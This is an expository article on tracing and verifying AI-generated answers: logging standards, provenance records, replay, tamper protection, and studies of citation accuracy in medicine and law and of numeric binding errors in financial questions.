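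The weakest links are those taken from the model's own output. A citation marks a source as supporting a claim, but a reviewer can confirm from the log only that the model produced the citation. The same limit applies to the model's stated reasoning. If the graph stores this declared support separately from support assessed by a judge, a reviewer can list the mismatches. Wang and colleagues use "citation error" for a declared link that no judge has confirmed, and "attribution gap" for a case where a source supports a claim but the answer doesn't cite it.

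A log can show what happened in a run but not what influenced the answer. More detailed logging doesn't help, because whether a step influenced the answer depends on what would have happened without that step, and the log covers only the run that took place.

For a system that auditors will examine later, Wang and colleagues recommend logging at the level of steps and putting the remaining resources into making those steps rerunnable and into a procedure for judging support. This is good advice as long as the record of each step includes the tool's inputs. A log that records only "calculator called, no error" would omit the 1.0, and Wang and colleagues note elsewhere in the survey that tool-using systems need to track individual inputs.

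### Logs, traces, PROV records and provenance in the answer

A plain log lists events in time order. It is the easiest option, and a developer can add one in an afternoon. For a short run like the dosing case, a log with full inputs and results would be enough to find the error. But each developer chooses a different format, and the log doesn't record how its entries are connected, so following one value through a few hundred of them is slow.

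OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It stores each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields, and joins related spans into a trace. An engineer can then follow one request through several programs, which is hard to do with separate logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* extends this to model calls, searches and tool calls. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response, since a request for "gpt-4" might go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". It also has fields for errors and for settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each piece of text.

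By default, however, the conventions leave out prompts, search queries, tool inputs and tool results, because these can be large and sensitive. A hospital could follow the conventions and still end up with a dosing trace that lists the model and the calculator, shows no errors, and omits both the 1.0 and the 50. Even when the recording of retrieved documents is turned on, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score for each document, not its text or version. A buyer who hears that a product "supports OpenTelemetry" should therefore ask which optional fields the supplier has turned on.

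The database company Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions were still in development, with no public date for a stable version, although the core ideas had settled. A firm that has to read its traces years from now should keep a copy of the version of the conventions it used.

PROV, an older standard published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes how data came about in terms of entities (the data), activities (the processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Its main advantage is that any program that supports the standard can follow the links. Wang and colleagues took use, generate and derive from PROV unchanged and built four of their other links by giving PROV relations a stronger meaning. PROV has no equivalent of support or contradict, because it records how an item came about and does not compare the content of items. A PROV record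 can show that the answer derives from the label without indicating whether the label justifies it.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover prompts, model responses, model settings and tool calls. The researchers demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model picks the print settings for each layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so a mistake on one layer can spread through thousands of others. Because the whole process is recorded in one graph, the researchers can query where bad data came in and which later decisions it affected. A hospital could use the same kind of query to find every dose that relied on a faulty laboratory result. The evaluation is preliminary, and the live link from the printer's sensors was still under development. The first implementation stored the language model's name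 and settings, but only an ID and a name for the agent itself. It did not store the versions of the agent's tools, which would be a serious omission in a hospital that had just changed its kidney-function calculator.

All of these methods store the record alongside the answer. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, instead trained a model to write provenance as part of the answer. With each sentence, the model names the tool call it relied on, the piece of evidence, and how the sentence relates to it: by quotation, compression or inference. A checking program then tests four things:

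1. The record has the right format.
2. The tool call took place.
3. The cited evidence really appears in its result.
4. The evidence supports the sentence in the way the model says.

During training, an answer received a reward only if it was correct and every provenance record passed. The reward was larger if the answer cited a larger share of the tool calls the model had made.

Yu and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,550 questions about images, using tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. TRACER answered 78.2% correctly and made 3,486 tool calls. The same base model, trained on tool use without provenance, answered 70.9% correctly and made 4,949 calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 54.4%, but it was not trained on this task, so the comparison between the two versions of the base model is more informative. About 89% of the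 evidence links that TRACER declared matched the benchmark's reference links, and it found about 92% of the reference links. A model wrote the reference links and another model helped to check them, so these two percentages partly measure agreement between models.

Rewarding the model for citing more of its tool calls made it more selective. Without this reward, tool calls rose to 4,251, and the share of declared links that matched the references fell to 74%. In professional work, though, the reward could discourage searches that are often worth making even if they find nothing to cite, such as a search for a more recent creatinine result or for a case that goes against the client.

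TRACER might also miss the dosing error. The sentence "his clearance is 50 mL/min" could cite the calculator call, quote its output correctly and pass all four checks. The links are still only the model's declarations of what it used, and Yu and colleagues state that their checks do not prove that the model causally used the evidence. In one of their examples, about a motorcycle manufacturer, the model ran text recognition on a photo but cited none of the output, and they describe that call as redundant. The model could have used the text without citing it, so the missing citation alone doesn't show that the call was redundant. Better evidence is that a later version of the model skipped the call and still got the answer right.

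### How much detail is worth keeping

A record of the whole run that holds only the question, the answer and the system version is easy to keep and shows who asked what and when. Recording each step is usually enough to find where a run went wrong. Tracking individual tool inputs shows which value went where, which is needed in the dosing case. Claim-by-claim records let a reviewer check each statement in an answer against its sources, but someone has to judge which passages support which claims, and ten claims with eight retrieved passages make 80 possible pairs. Records of single words or word fragments are the hardest to keep, and few reviewers will read them.

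Storing the model's full input at every step can take a lot of space in a long run, because each input may repeat everything from the earlier steps. If every step adds one unit of text, the stored inputs total n(n + 1)/2 units for n steps, which is 10 units for four steps and 5,050 for 100. Storing only what each step added takes 100 units for the 100-step run, and software can rebuild the full inputs from these additions. If the controlling program shortens or summarises earlier text to make room, it has to save the shortened text as well. Otherwise, the rebuilt input will contain details that the model did not receive at that step.

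There is no agreed way to measure whether a trace is complete. Wang and colleagues suggest testing a tracing system on an artificial run in which another program records everything, then counting what the system missed. Among the 25 entries in their catalogue, they found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence to final answer. Their survey was selective rather than exhaustive, and they had no independent second coder. A buyer should still ask what a supplier means by "full traceability".

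### Running it again

A program can replay a run by giving the model the stored search and tool results, or by repeating the searches on live databases. Only the stored results recreate the original conditions. If the hospital repeats the dosing question on the live record a week later, the search might find the 1.5 and the system might recommend the half dose. The engineers could then conclude that the error had gone away, when only the search results had changed.

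Stored results work as long as the replayed model makes the same requests as in the original run. If it searches for "latest creatinine" instead of "creatinine", the trace may have no matching result. A frozen snapshot, meaning a saved copy of the documents and the search index, can answer the new request. The index is saved too because rebuilding it can change which passages a search returns, even if the documents stay the same. Keeping dated snapshots is practical for a fixed library of drug labels or court decisions, but copying an entire hospital record system for every run is not. Some databases keep the history of every entry and can show the data as it stood at a given moment. This serves the same purpose if the hospital also keeps late arrivals and corrections separate from the original entries.

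The model's own output can vary too, even with identical inputs. Many systems choose each piece of text partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the most probable piece every time, but that doesn't always remove the variation. Computers round off decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. A busy server may group requests differently at different times, which can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two candidates for the next piece are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the text may differ from that point on. Using the same seed, the number that starts the random choices, makes the same result only "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry.

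The original trace is therefore the only reliable evidence of what happened. Replay is for testing what would have happened under other conditions, such as a different creatinine value. According to Wang and colleagues, testing dependence takes one replay for each possible link, but where output varies, each test needs several replays, both with and without the change. Replay also requires access to the same model, which an organisation can archive only if it can download it.

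### Protecting the record and the people in it

The operator of a system can edit an ordinary log. This matters little when engineers use the log to fix their own software, but a great deal when a patient's lawyer asks a hospital what its system did. Wang and colleagues looked at 27 entries for representative systems, and none of the published descriptions reported traces that were signed or otherwise protected against tampering. Some products may have such protection without describing it.

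A hash chain is an established way to detect changes to a log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone later changes the 1.0 in step 1 to 1.5, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one recorded in step 2. An operator who controls the whole file could recalculate every later hash, so the organisation has to regularly send the latest hash to an outside party or a timestamping service. Anyone holding that copy can then detect an edit to an earlier entry. A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged, and an intact chain can still contain a wrong judgement about whether a source supports a claim.

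A full record also creates a confidentiality problem, because it copies sensitive material into another system. A dosing trace contains part of a patient's chart. A legal research trace might include a search for the weakest point in the client's case. At an investment firm, the list of companies an agent looked up could reveal a trade the firm hasn't made yet.

One remedy is to store the content apart from the technical record, as OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems that handle sensitive data. Engineers can then look at timings and errors without opening patient charts, and a clinical reviewer can see both. OpenTelemetry's conventions do not yet define a way to link a trace to content stored elsewhere, so each organisation has to set up its own.

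Removing identifying details has limited benefit because it can also remove information a reviewer needs. A standard method under US health privacy rules reduces most dates to the year. In the dosing case, a reviewer could still tell the two creatinine results apart by date because they come from different years, but not if they came from January and November of the same year.

Hashing a value doesn't automatically keep it secret either. There are only about 200 creatinine values between 0.1 and 20.0 to one decimal place, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. Combining each value with a long, secret random number before hashing prevents this.

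Privacy and tamper protection can also conflict. A firm that has to delete a client's data can remove the text and keep its hash, so the chain stays intact, but nobody can then check what the entry said. The same problem arises when an organisation shows an outside auditor only part of a trace. Wang and colleagues warn that selective disclosure can leave out exactly what the auditor needs. If a hospital hands over only the sources the dosing answer cites, the auditor will get last year's creatinine and the label, but not this week's result.

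## Checking that cited sources exist and support the claims

A reviewer who has the trace can check the answer against its sources. They split the answer into claims, find the passage cited for each one, confirm that the source exists and is current, judge whether it supports the claim, and look for contrary sources that the answer left out. Software can now do much of this work.

### From the answer to the source

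The dosing system's answer was to give the full dose because clearance is 50 mL/min. It contains at least three claims: that the man's clearance is 50 now, that the label allows the full dose at that clearance, and that nothing else about him calls for a smaller one. The last claim is unstated, but a doctor who follows the advice relies on it.

Each claim has to make sense alone and keep its qualifiers. Suppose an answer states that a drug raised the risk of bleeding in patients over 75 during the first month. If a reviewer shortens this to "the drug raises the risk of bleeding", they may accept a source about younger patients. If they split the claim too finely, they might find one source about patients over 75 and another about bleeding, but none that connects the two. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software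 that breaks a long medical answer into single facts and checks each against retrieved documents.

A citation to a 60-page guideline is hard to check until someone finds the relevant paragraph. If the trace stores the passage the model received, the reviewer can start there but should then open the original. The passage may omit a heading that limits it to children, or an exception in the next paragraph.

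To confirm that a source exists, the reviewer has to match its details, such as a case name, as well as its citation number. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The number belongs to a real decision, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so someone who checked only the number would accept the citation. The reviewer also has to check that the source is current, since a journal may have retracted the article, a manufacturer may have revised the drug label, or a company may have restated its accounts.

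A cited passage may support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Passages that do neither cause the most trouble, because a quick reader can mistake a passage on the right subject for support. For example, a study that found more strokes among people taking a drug does not establish that the drug caused them. Even a source that supports the claim may be a post-rationalization, meaning that the model reached its answer without relying on the source and cited it afterward. Reviewers cannot detect this just by reading the source.

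*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is good enough for what the reader plans to do. The second depends on the source's study design, date, population and institutional authority. For example, a report on two patients can support the claim that a drug helped them, but it is a poor reason to prescribe the drug to someone else.

To look for contrary sources, the reviewer can ask for every creatinine result instead of one, remove a date filter, or search for the opposite of the claim. Any passages the trace lists as found but rejected by the retriever are good places to start. No search proves that nothing was missed, so the reviewer should record what they searched for and where.

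### Two ways to score an answer

Two percentages summarise such a check. Citation precision is the share of cited claims that their citations support. The share of claims supported is the number of these supported claims divided by the number of all claims, including those with no citation.

Suppose an answer contains 10 claims. Eight have citations, and the reviewer finds that the cited sources support six of those:

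citation precision = 6 / 8 = 75%

share of claims supported = 6 / 10 = 60%

If the system deleted the two bad citations and left the text alone, its citation precision would rise to 100%, but the share of claims supported would stay at 60%. A buyer who sees only a supplier's citation precision should therefore ask how many claims had no citation.

*MedCite* (2025), a framework for generating and evaluating medical citations, reports both precision and recall, and its recall is close to the share of claims supported. Other researchers score each answer as a whole and pass it only if its sources support every claim, a standard the 10-claim answer fails.

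None of these scores reflects how important a claim is or what the answer leaves out. An answer with nine well-sourced claims about a disease and one unsupported claim about the dose will score 90%. An answer can also score 100% while omitting a result that would have changed the advice.

### Medical citations

In an early large study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program called SourceCheckup to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, using 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support. These models are now old, so the figures are a baseline rather than current error rates.

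*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the study that used a different sample, found that around 30% of statements from GPT-4 with retrieval lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were scattered at random, only about 17% of five-statement answers would have none (0.7⁵). Just over half of the answers had none, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of the answers. A reviewer who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer closely.

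In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. The diseases came in three pairs that doctors easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. Each entry in PubMed, a public database of medical literature, has its own identifying number, and the researchers looked up every one that appeared in the answers.

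When four models were not told to cite sources, three gave no PubMed identifiers and the fourth gave two, both for papers in unrelated fields. One model gave 89 references in the form "Wolfe et al., 2016", but a PubMed search for that example returned more than 600 papers.

The researchers then told three models to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim:

| Model | Identifiers cited | Paper in the right field | Real paper in an unrelated field | No such paper |
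|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

A program that checked only whether the papers existed would have passed 94% of the identifiers from Claude Opus 4.6. The 15.3% counted as relevant is a generous figure, because it includes any paper about neuromuscular disease, whether or not the paper supported the claim. However, these models wrote identifiers from what they had learned in training, so the finding doesn't apply directly to a system that searches PubMed and copies identifiers from the search results.

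Ahmed and colleagues built a system of that second kind. They extracted facts from PubMed records and curated medical references, stored them in a graph with their identifiers, and had GPT-4.1 write answers from the relevant entries. All 203 identifiers it cited were real and in the right field. When the same model was given overlapping source texts as plain passages, it produced no verifiable citations. The researchers conclude that traceability requires the graph structure, but the plain passages came without PubMed identifiers, so the model had none to copy. A fairer comparison would have attached an identifier to each passage.

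Their main measure, the provenance gap, is the share of expected clinical features that an answer covers minus the share of claims with verifiable citations. The second share is first reduced for unreliable citations. The gap was 0.743 for GPT-4.1 alone and 0.366 with the graph, while coverage stayed about the same. The measure is rough because one share is of clinical features and the other is of claims.

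Only 37% of the claims in the graph-based answers had a citation beside them. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless call the answers 100% verifiable, because the system stores all the evidence supplied for each answer. That evidence averaged 181 graph entries per scenario. A doctor checking an uncited claim would have to work out which of those entries it came from.

The researchers also tested support, on 200 pairs of claims and cited papers. A language model read each claim with the paper's abstract and found that the abstract directly supported 53% of the claims, contradicted 1%, and did neither for the other 46%. The study's summary reports 99% agreement on claim support, but that figure includes every claim that the abstract didn't contradict. It includes two papers that a neurologist had marked as off-topic, which appeared seven times in the sample and which the model labelled neutral each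 time. Under the definition of support used here, the result is 53%, though the true figure could be higher because the full papers may support claims that their abstracts don't mention.

Three neurologists rated, on a five-point scale, how easily they could trace each answer's claims to published sources, without knowing which system had written it. They scored the graph-based answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher than answers from GPT-4.1 alone. The smallest difference came from a trainee, who marked the system down for citing facts that specialists know by heart. Such citations raise a system's scores but don't save specialists any work.

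A reviewer who checks an answer only against the system's stored evidence can also miss errors in that evidence. Ahmed and colleagues planted 15 false statements in the evidence. GPT-4.1 repeated two of them, including the claim that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard treatment. The stored evidence would have supported that claim, so a reviewer would have had to open the cited paper to find the error.

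### DeepRare and a misplaced citation

The DeepRare system suggests diagnoses for people with rare diseases, using more than 40 specialised tools and attaching references to its reasoning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) released their paper on it as a preprint, and *Nature* published it in February 2026 as *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*.

Ten specialists reviewed 180 of DeepRare's cases, which produced a figure of 95.4%. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement on the reasoning chains, but according to the body, the specialists judged the references. The figure therefore shows that DeepRare's references were usually accurate, not that 95.4% of its inferences were sound or its diagnoses right. Ahmed and colleagues report that its first-ranked diagnosis was correct in 57.18% of cases. They also note that Zhao and colleagues themselves list two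 recurring faults: plausible web addresses that don't exist, and irrelevant references cited in support of a wrong diagnosis.

*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026), a review of medical agents, gives a different figure. It says that clinicians evaluated DeepRare on 50 complex cases and that expert agreement was 95.2%, and it cites *MedAgent-Pro* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) for this. That paper exists and is about AI agents for medical diagnosis, so the citation would pass a quick check. But it presents a different system, tested on glaucoma, heart disease and medical images. Its clinicians scored answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and clarity. The main text does not mention DeepRare or contain the figure of 95.2%.

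The citation therefore fails the support check, and the 95.4% from DeepRare's own paper is the figure to use. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper on models of visual attention as a source for DeepRare. Its title begins with "DeepRare", but those models are unrelated to rare diseases. A search by name would find the paper, and only someone who read past the first word of the title would notice the mistake.

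### Why support is harder to judge in law

Many statements in a court opinion are not part of what the court decided. The judge may summarise the losing side's argument, describe what a lower court held, or comment on a question that the case didn't raise. Suppose an opinion states that, according to the tenant, notice by email is sufficient, and rejects the argument two pages later. A search for "notice by email is sufficient" will find an exact match in the first passage, even though the case stands for the opposite.

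The holding can also be narrower than the sentence in the brief. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the original brief states that "these rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge. The altered version concerns the same case and subject but states, much more broadly, that no private policies can support such a claim under Kansas law.

Even a correctly quoted holding may be of no use. A later court may have overruled it, which a reader can't tell from the original opinion. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions and how they treated the earlier one. The decision may also come from a court that the judge doesn't have to follow, so whether a case supports a point depends partly on where the lawyer is filing. A California trial judge has to follow the California Supreme Court but can ignore a Texas appeals court, however well its opinion fits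 the argument.

Searching real case law reduces invented citations but doesn't solve these problems. Demir describes a preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting results. The tools retrieved legal documents before answering. Some suppliers had marketed theirs as free of hallucinations, but the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The products have changed since, so these rates may not apply to the current versions. They are also shares of queries, so they can't be compared directly with SourceCheckup's share of unsupported statements.

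Even the simplest citation errors have not declined steadily in newer models. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT released up to late 2025. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and number did not match. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for early versions to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also produced more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

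### How well software checks legal citations

The same researchers built a benchmark to find out how much of this checking can be automated. It has 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain an error. Most excerpts come from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and the researchers inserted errors into half of those. The remaining 300 are statements of what a case held, written by language models.

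The five kinds of error are a case that doesn't exist, a name that doesn't match the number, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a misstated holding. The researchers tested five models with and without a program that let them search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent program, running Claude Opus 4.8.

| System | Errors found | Flags that were correct | False alarms per 100 real errors |
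|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without searches | 58.2% | 36.9% | about 100 |
| GPT-5 with searches | 84.4% | 40.8% | about 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with searches | 66.9% | 16.9% | about 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | about 20 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 with searches finds about 84. Since those make up 40.8% of its flags, it raises about 207 flags in total, of which about 122 are wrong. Claude Code raises far fewer false alarms but misses more than a third of the errors. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary lookup, while a missed error can lead to a court sanction, so many lawyers would reasonably accept GPT-5's extra flags.

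False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags on an ordinary brief than on the benchmark, because roughly a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error and a careful lawyer's brief should have far fewer. Some flags counted as false may have been useful, since the checker found more than ten typing errors that the original human authors had made.

GPT-5 with searches found 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated holdings and only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Detecting altered quotations takes little legal judgement, because a program with the original text can compare the words. The inserted alterations changed only a word or two, such as "falls within" to "resides within". Wrong page numbers are hard to detect because many free copies of opinions don't have page numbers. Of the opinions the systems retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

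Access to case databases also explains many of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup on CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the rest through other sources. A careful checker has to report "not found in this database" separately from "does not exist". Commercial databases have better coverage, but Liu and colleagues report charges of up to $100 per query. In Canada, a free public database covers nearly all court decisions since 2001, so failing to find a recent case there is much stronger evidence that the case is made up.

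The benchmark does not test for overruled cases, cases from the wrong court or omitted contrary authority. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so a checker that relies on it could not reliably identify overruled cases. The excerpts are also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Even on these excerpts, GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of runs. In the categories the researchers reviewed, more than a third of the errors it missed were ones it hadn't finished checking. A report from such a checker should list the citations it didn't get to.

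### A second language model as judge

Most automatic checks use another language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. This makes it practical to check every pair of claim and passage in an answer, which few people would do by hand.

The early SourceCheckup study found that GPT-4, used in this way, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. *MedCite* also reports that its automatic scores correlate well with experts' annotations. But an agreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. If doctors accept 70% of the pairs, a judge that accepts every pair will agree with them 70% of the time without catching any unsupported claims. A buyer should ask what share of the unsupported claims the judge caught.

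A model judging answers also needs to see the source. Ahmed and colleagues asked three models to rate how verifiable each answer was on a five-point scale, using only the answer itself. The judges gave 4.34 to the answers GPT-4.1 wrote without sources and 4.59 to those based on the graph, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were rating whether the text looked well referenced. When the researchers added a report showing which PubMed identifiers existed and what the papers were about, the score for the answers without sources fell to 1.38, while the score for those based on the graph stayed high, at 4.65.

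The judges' agreement with each other also rose from −0.09 to 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But all three were reading the same report, so an error in it would have misled them all. They agreed less consistently with human experts. The informed judges' ratings of verifiability had a correlation of 0.73 with those of one pair of neurologists, and 0.25 with those of another pair on a larger set of answers.

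Two models can make the same mistake without sharing a report, because developers train them on similar text. Demir tested this kind of weakness with passages from court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick that case's holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the right choice was "none of these". Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. In one passage about remedies, all six picked the same wrong holding, which was also about remedies, and a lawyer might have taken their agreement as strong confirmation.

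Demir ran inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. The best of the six still answered 88.2% correctly when the right holding was always on the list. A high score on that kind of test is therefore weak evidence of what a judge will do when no source fits.

A second judge helps less the more often it is wrong about the same claims as the first. Suppose each judge misses 12 of every 100 unsupported claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one or two of the 100 (0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%). If the second judge misses half of the claims that the first one misses, both will miss six. A hospital or law firm can measure this overlap by giving both judges claims that its own experts have already checked.

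Using a different kind of model may help. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model selected the same one halved its wrong citations, but people had to review the disagreements. The most cautious decision model also selected "none of these" for 26.2% of the passages whose correct holding was on the list. Decision models are built on language models, which may be one reason half of the wrong citations remained.

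### What a person still has to read

A lawyer still has to read every authority cited in a court filing, because even GPT-5 with searches missed about one error in six. An automatic check can flag the citations to read first, while there is still time to replace them. The lawyer also has to run a citator and search for authority that supports the other side.

Doctors have less time, so they should begin with the claims that would change the treatment if they were wrong. They or a colleague should read the sources for those claims and not rely on a judge's verdict or an abstract. Uncited claims should get the same priority if the treatment depends on them. Background facts that the doctor already knows can wait, even if most of the citations support them.

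In the dosing case, the reviewer then only has to read the label's paragraph on kidney function and the patient's full list of creatinine results. A second model that checks only the cited sources would not check that full list.

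## Checking numbers, units and tool inputs

A number can appear in its source and still be the wrong one to use, as with last year's creatinine in the dosing case. It is easy to pick the wrong figure from a financial report, because a single report can contain hundreds that look alike and differ only in year, unit or subsidiary.

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the video-game company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which it had copied exactly from a genuine holdings report, but this was the holding of only one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645 shares across three firms that file separate reports, so the answer was too small by a factor of about 11,000.

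Searching the report for "256" would have seemed to confirm the answer. Comparing the answer with the correct total would have exposed the error, but a reviewer rarely has that total. Even with it, the mismatch would not show whether the system had misread a digit, used the wrong unit or picked the wrong firm.

### The five parts of a binding

A number's binding is what it refers to. Zhu and colleagues divide it into five parts, and their tests produced failures of every kind:

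| Part | What it settles | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose number it is | One firm's 256 shares reported as the Point72 group's |
| Concept | Which quantity it measures | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year ($4,892 million) reported as all its debt due within a year ($4,955 million) |
| Period | Which date or period it covers | Microsoft's debt figure from a first-quarter report given as the year-end figure |
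| Unit | What one unit of it is worth | $542 of deferred pay at JPMorgan reported as $0.54 million |
| Scope | How much it includes | One affiliate's 23,240,649 Broadcom shares reported as the Prudential group's total of 28,526,203 |

Entity and scope often go wrong together, as they did for Point72.

The information needed to interpret a number may not appear near it. Large investment managers in the US list their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. They gave values in thousands of dollars on forms filed before 3 January 2023, and have given them in dollars since. A system that copies a position's value from the last two reports for 2022 may therefore wrongly show that it grew a thousandfold. Amendments can also cause errors, because some replace the earlier rows and others add to them. An affiliated firm's shares count towards a group's total only if the reports link them to the group through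 a column that lists other managers.

### How NumTrace checks a number

NumTrace has 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all from the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Form 13F is the subject of 220 questions, executives' deferred pay of 200, and ordinary financial statements of 120. The researchers froze the collection so that later filings could not change the correct answers, then wrote rules to extract those answers. A programmer who rebuilt the rules from their written description got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled answers.

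Each system under test goes through four stages:

1. Retrieve: the model writes up to six search queries, and each returns five passages.
2. Extract: the model quotes every line whose number it needs, and notes what the number refers to.
3. Calculate: the model chooses a scale and a formula, and the controlling program does the arithmetic.
4. Synthesize: the model writes a short report with a citation after each number.

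The model gets no help with the concept, period, unit or scope beyond the question itself, because the test is meant to measure whether it can work these out.

Scoring software then marks each number in the report as pass or fail on value, binding and support. A number passes on value if its digits match the cited source and any arithmetic is right. This check ignores scale, so "$0.54 million" passes for a source figure of $542. A number passes on binding if it refers to what the report says it refers to, so "$0.54 million" fails here because the unit is wrong. A number passes on support if the source is authoritative and current and backs both the number and its binding, which is a stricter test than many support checks for text. The Point72 answer passes on value but fails on binding and support.

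Zhu and colleagues call a claim that passes on value but fails on binding a "right number, wrong account" error. Its rate is

r = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

where N is the number of claims the software could score, Vᵢ is 1 if claim i passes on value and 0 if it fails, and Bᵢ is the same for binding. Each term is 1 only when the value is right and the binding is wrong.

The overall pass rates don't determine this rate. Suppose two systems each make 100 claims, of which 90 pass the value check and 90 pass the binding check. In the first system, the same 10 claims fail both checks, so the rate is zero. In the second, 10 claims fail on value and a different 10 fail on binding, so the rate is 10%. A buyer comparing products should therefore ask for the results of both checks on each claim.

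### Results for three systems

| System | Claims scored | Value passed | Binding passed | Support passed | Right number, wrong account | Binding passed, group holdings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% | 43.0% |

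The systems rarely miscopied a number. Of the claims that failed at least one check, between 68% and 82% gave a correct number for the wrong thing. That share includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, it is between 54% and 72%.

Questions about group holdings were the hardest for all three systems. About 91% of these claims passed on value, but fewer than half passed on binding. When a question asked about one manager's own position on the same form, 88% to 100% of claims passed on binding. The systems could evidently read the form, so the difficulty was deciding which firms to count. In half of the right-number errors on group questions, the system gave one firm's own position as the group total.

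The scores on group holdings, though low, may still overstate how well the systems do. In 24 of the 60 group questions, no other firm's shares counted that quarter, so the manager's own holding was the correct total. A system that never looked for affiliated firms could get those right.

A wrong binding can also produce the correct number by luck. In one case, a system copied a 50% limit from Apple's 2024 proxy statement when the question was about 2022. The limit was the same in both years, so a reviewer who compared the claim with the correct answer would have accepted it. Across the three systems, 37 claims matched the correct value despite a wrong binding. A system that uses the wrong year's document will give a wrong answer whenever the limit differs between the two years.

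### How far to trust these figures

The results on group holdings come from only nine usable groups. When the researchers repeatedly resampled those groups, the plausible range for Claude's 48.5% was 29% to 68%. Each system answered each question only once, so the results do not show how much its answers vary from run to run.

Claude also refused to give about 17% of the requested values, GPT about 18% and DeepSeek 3%. Refusing questions it would have got wrong raises a system's pass rate. The software also left 37% of Claude's numbers unscored, against 4% of GPT's and 21% of DeepSeek's, mostly because it had no reference information for the cited source. Zhu and colleagues therefore do not rank the systems.

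The scoring software was itself a large source of error. In an early sample of 224 apparent failures by Claude, 172 were the software's mistakes, such as counting a refusal as a missing answer. Fixing the software raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to Claude's output. Readers of an automatic checker's failure rate should ask how many of the failures a person has looked at.

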